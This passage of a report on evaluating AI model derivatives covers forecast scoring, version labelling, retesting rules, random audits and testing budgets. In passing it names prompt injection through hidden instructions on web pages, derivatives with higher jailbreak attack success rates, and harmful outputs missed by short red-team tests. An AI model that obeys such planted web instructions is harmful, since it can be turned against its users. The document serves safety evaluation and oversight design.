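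Staff should not know in advance which derivatives the company will pick, or they might take extra care over those. They need to forecast test failures, not flaws, because nobody can observe a flaw that the test misses. If 7% of derivatives are flawed and the test catches 80% of flaws, only 5.6% will fail.

If the first forecasts averaged 10%, the second averaged 2%, and about 7% of the derivatives failed, the company's own records would show the distortion described in the browsing example.

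A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score. It counts a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, takes the difference between the forecast and the outcome, squares it, and averages the results. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 2% scores 0.02² = 0.0004 if the derivative passes and 0.98² = 0.9604 if it fails. Suppose one team forecasts 2% for each of 20 derivatives, and another forecasts 7%:

| Failures among the 20 | Score for forecasting 2% | Score for forecasting 7% |
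|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0049 |
| 1 | 0.0484 | 0.0479 |
| 2 | 0.0964 | 0.0909 |

If the true failure rate is 7%, there is still a 23% chance that none of the 20 fails, in which case the overconfident team gets the better score. A company that rewarded teams for their scores on small samples would therefore sometimes reward overconfidence.

Even if all 20 sampled derivatives pass, up to about 14% of derivatives made the same way could still fail. The exact calculation behind the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 13.9%, the same limit that *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports for a different test with no failures in 20. Lowering the limit to 5% takes 59 derivatives with no failures, or about 45 if the company accepts 90% confidence, as in an example from *CORE-RL* (2026).

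A sample of about 100 derivatives would usually be enough to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 7% one. If the 2% forecasts were right, five or more derivatives would fail only about 5% of the time, but if the true rate were 7%, that would happen 84% of the time. Most companies couldn't fully test 100 derivatives in a year, so they would have to combine several years' results or pool their data with other companies.

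### Saying exactly what passed

The easiest remedy is to report the exact version, date, tools and instructions that the result covers, instead of writing only "the model passed". A reader told that the original model passed "without web access" can see that a version with browsing differs from the one tested.

Developers seldom publish this much detail. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer models to programmers online. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the fixed version it had tested, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that they were using the tested version. For instance, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 has results for "gpt-5-thinking", but programmers choose among dated versions that the card doesn't mention. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in 19 months.

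The lack of such information can also hamper investigations. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), regulators investigating Grok in late 2025 could not clearly distinguish the version that had produced harmful output from the one xAI deployed as a fix.

Better labels are technically feasible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a code computed from its contents, so an evaluator can later check that nothing has changed. But Abraham and Bucknall looked only at public information, and a developer's staff may know exactly which version passed.

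There is little evidence that more precise labels would improve anyone's judgment. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosures such as nutrition labels and privacy notices often fail to inform people, though they expect software developers to use disclosures better than consumers do. The headline experiments suggest that listing untested versions would also help, since people may assume that a version with no listed result has passed.

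### Testing what changed

A company can limit how much it retests after each change. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends reopening only the parts of an evaluation that an update affects, and *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends choosing in advance a small set of cases that are most likely to change the conclusion. For the browsing version, these might include web pages with hidden instructions, and dangerous questions that the original version failed to answer only because it couldn't look up a fact.

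Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes a rule for deciding how much to retest. It depends on the size of the change and on how much the old result relied on the part that changed:

| How much the result relied on that part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Discard the result |
| Somewhat | Do nothing | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | Do nothing | Do nothing | Review |

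The rule works only if people record in advance what each result relies on. Boeing's engineers, for example, failed to recognize how much more the angle sensor would matter once MCAS relied on it. Srivastava partly addresses this problem by requiring a retest after anything bigger than a patch if the record lists no dependencies. A series of small patches could still add up to a large change without triggering a retest, so he advises companies to set a limit on the total. He presents the scheme as an untested proposal.

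A short test can also miss harmful behavior by luck. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that if a model responds harmfully to one request in 1,000, a test of 313 requests will find nothing 73% of the time. Results can also depend on the model's settings. When Fraser and colleagues let their fine-tuned Llama models choose words more randomly, the models' average harmfulness rose, while the Mistral models showed no clear change. Testers should therefore use the same settings as customers and repeat the test.

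Full tests of a random sample would show how much the short tests miss. They may also make people more careful, since any derivative might be picked. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly put half of 473 factories under a new system with four parts:

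- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, and the factories also polluted less. But the experiment can't show how much the random checks contributed, because all four parts of the new system were introduced at once. The auditors also had a financial reason to misreport, so this is better evidence about dishonesty than about sincere overconfidence.

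### Expiry dates and safety margins

Putting an expiry date on an approval forces a company to review the system again even if nobody suspects a problem. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) recommends regular retesting because a provider can replace a model without telling the businesses that use it. In Srivastava's scheme, approval lasts at most 90 days for the systems that most need monitoring and a year for those that least need it.

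Expiry dates make people spend time retesting systems that haven't changed, and people may rush to meet the dates, as Anthropic found when its policy required tests every three months. Expiry dates also don't prompt a test of a derivative that launches two weeks after its original passes. They are most useful against slow changes, such as better scaffolds and a buildup of small updates.

With a safety margin, the original has to pass by enough that a somewhat worse derivative would still be acceptable. It is hard to know how much worse a derivative could be. Suppose a company accepts an attack success rate of up to 20%. The published derivatives that Behrouzi and colleagues tested were on average 9.3 percentage points worse than their originals, so if an original had a rate of 10%, a typical derivative would stay just within the limit. But the worst derivative was 32.3 points worse, an increase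 that would exceed the limit even if the original's rate were 0%.

Margins for dangerous capabilities have a similar problem. Barnett and Thiergart criticize the "safety buffer" in early company policies, which assumed that warning signs would appear well before a dangerous ability. They argue that the gap could be smaller than expected, or that both could appear at once. A margin is therefore reasonable when a company has measured how much similar changes usually matter, but it offers little protection against a new kind of flaw. For example, a model that refuses nearly every harmful question in chat might still follow instructions on a malicious web page.

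### Making the estimate before seeing the result

People could estimate the derivative's risk before they learn the original's evaluation result, then revise the estimate and explain the change. This takes perhaps an hour and produces the two written estimates that developers' public records lack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts also make their first estimates alone, then discuss and revise them, which would keep a confident colleague from influencing everyone's first estimate.

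Forensic scientists use a similar method to avoid working backward from a suspect. As *Biased and Biasing* explains, examiners study the evidence from the crime before they see the suspect's material. The FBI emphasized this order more after it wrongly identified a man named Mayfield.

Auditors also seem to judge more critically when they form their expectations before seeing a client's unaudited figures. *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance* (Pike, Curtis and Chui, 2013) reports an experiment in which auditors who had already seen the figures favored explanations and information suggesting that they were reasonable.

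Studies of accuracy are less encouraging. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.1 million women in England whose breast scans were each examined by two readers. The second reader was more likely to agree with the first's decision to call a woman back for more tests when that decision was visible. Hiding it lowered the odds of a callback by about 8%, but made no clear difference to how many cancers the readers found. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes an experiment in which people predicted the risk that someone would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing an AI's recommendation were not clearly more accurate than those who saw it from the start.

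The benefit for AI developers is therefore uncertain, but the method takes little effort, and no information is lost because people still see the original's result in the end. The main practical problem is that everyone on a team may already know the original passed. To avoid this, the company would have to collect the first estimates before the original's tests finish or ask staff from another team.

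Training people to resist bias has weaker support. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 adequate studies of whether the effects of such training last at least two weeks or carry over to other situations. Most of the training games still had an effect weeks later, but only one study tested whether people applied the lessons in a different setting. The review concludes that there is too little evidence that training improves real decisions. A company would probably do better to change the order in which its staff see information than to train them to resist bias.

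### A separate reviewer for the similarity claim

Someone who didn't build the derivative could review the claim that it is similar enough to the original. The reviewer would list the differences and ask how each might introduce a flaw, ideally before reading the team's conclusion.

Breast screening gives an idea of the benefits and drawbacks of a second opinion. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two readers independently examined 99,013 scans. The first reader's callbacks led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second reader called back another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The second reader therefore increased the number of cancers found by 13%, but also added 530 false alarms.

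False alarms of this kind might be worthwhile for an AI developer. If a reviewer's requests for tests were right as often as the second reader's extra callbacks, the developer would spend about $3 million for each $10 million flaw it caught, using the figures from the earlier cost example. An AI reviewer's success rate could be very different.

The reviewer also needs to be independent of the launch team. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, auditors under Gujarat's old system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particle pollution, when 59% actually did. A colleague whose bonus depends on the launch date has a similar conflict of interest. An outsider would have less reason to be lenient but would need confidential details, like those METR needed to compare Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.

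### Dividing a fixed testing budget

Testing everything equally could leave too little time for the riskiest systems. A second experiment in India supports this objection. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of pollution inspections at some factories and assigned the extra inspections at random. Those factories complied only slightly more, and the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, those at five or more times the legal limit.

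When the regulator decided for itself where to inspect, it visited half the factories less than once a year and those it expected to pollute most up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. But they also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution.

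An AI company should therefore spend most of its budget on the derivatives it considers riskiest. But a distortion would affect its risk ratings too. If staff put too much trust in an original system that passed its evaluation, they will rate its derivatives as low-risk and never test them, so they won't discover the mistake. Srivastava therefore proposes keeping part of the budget for random audits.

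In an invented example, a company has 50 derivatives and a budget of 40 units. A deep test costs four units and catches 90% of flaws, while a basic check costs one unit and catches 50%. Staff have correctly picked out five risky derivatives, each with a 40% chance of a flaw. They think the other 45 each have a 2% chance, but the true figure might be 7%. On average, the company would find this many flaws:

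| How the company spends the 40 units | If the others' risk is 2% | If it is 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Deep tests of the five risky derivatives and five others | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Deep tests of the five risky derivatives, basic checks of 20 others picked at random | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Basic checks of 40 derivatives picked at random from all 50 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The mixed plan is best in both cases. To choose the split, the company can compare how many flaws it would find with the next unit of spending. Replacing a basic check of a risky derivative with a deep test costs three more units and finds 0.16 more flaws on average, or about 0.05 per unit. One unit spent on a basic check of a less risky derivative finds 0.01 flaws on average if that derivative's risk is 2%, and 0.035 if it is 7%. Deep tests of the risky derivatives are therefore the better use of money unless the risk of the other derivatives is above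 about 11%. The case for deep tests is stronger if flaws in the risky derivatives would also do more damage.

The random checks also help correct the ratings. If the others' risk is 7%, the 20 checks have a 51% chance of finding at least one flaw in the first year, compared with 18% if the risk is 2%. One year's results are weak evidence, but the company can record them alongside its staff's forecasts and adjust the split as results accumulate.
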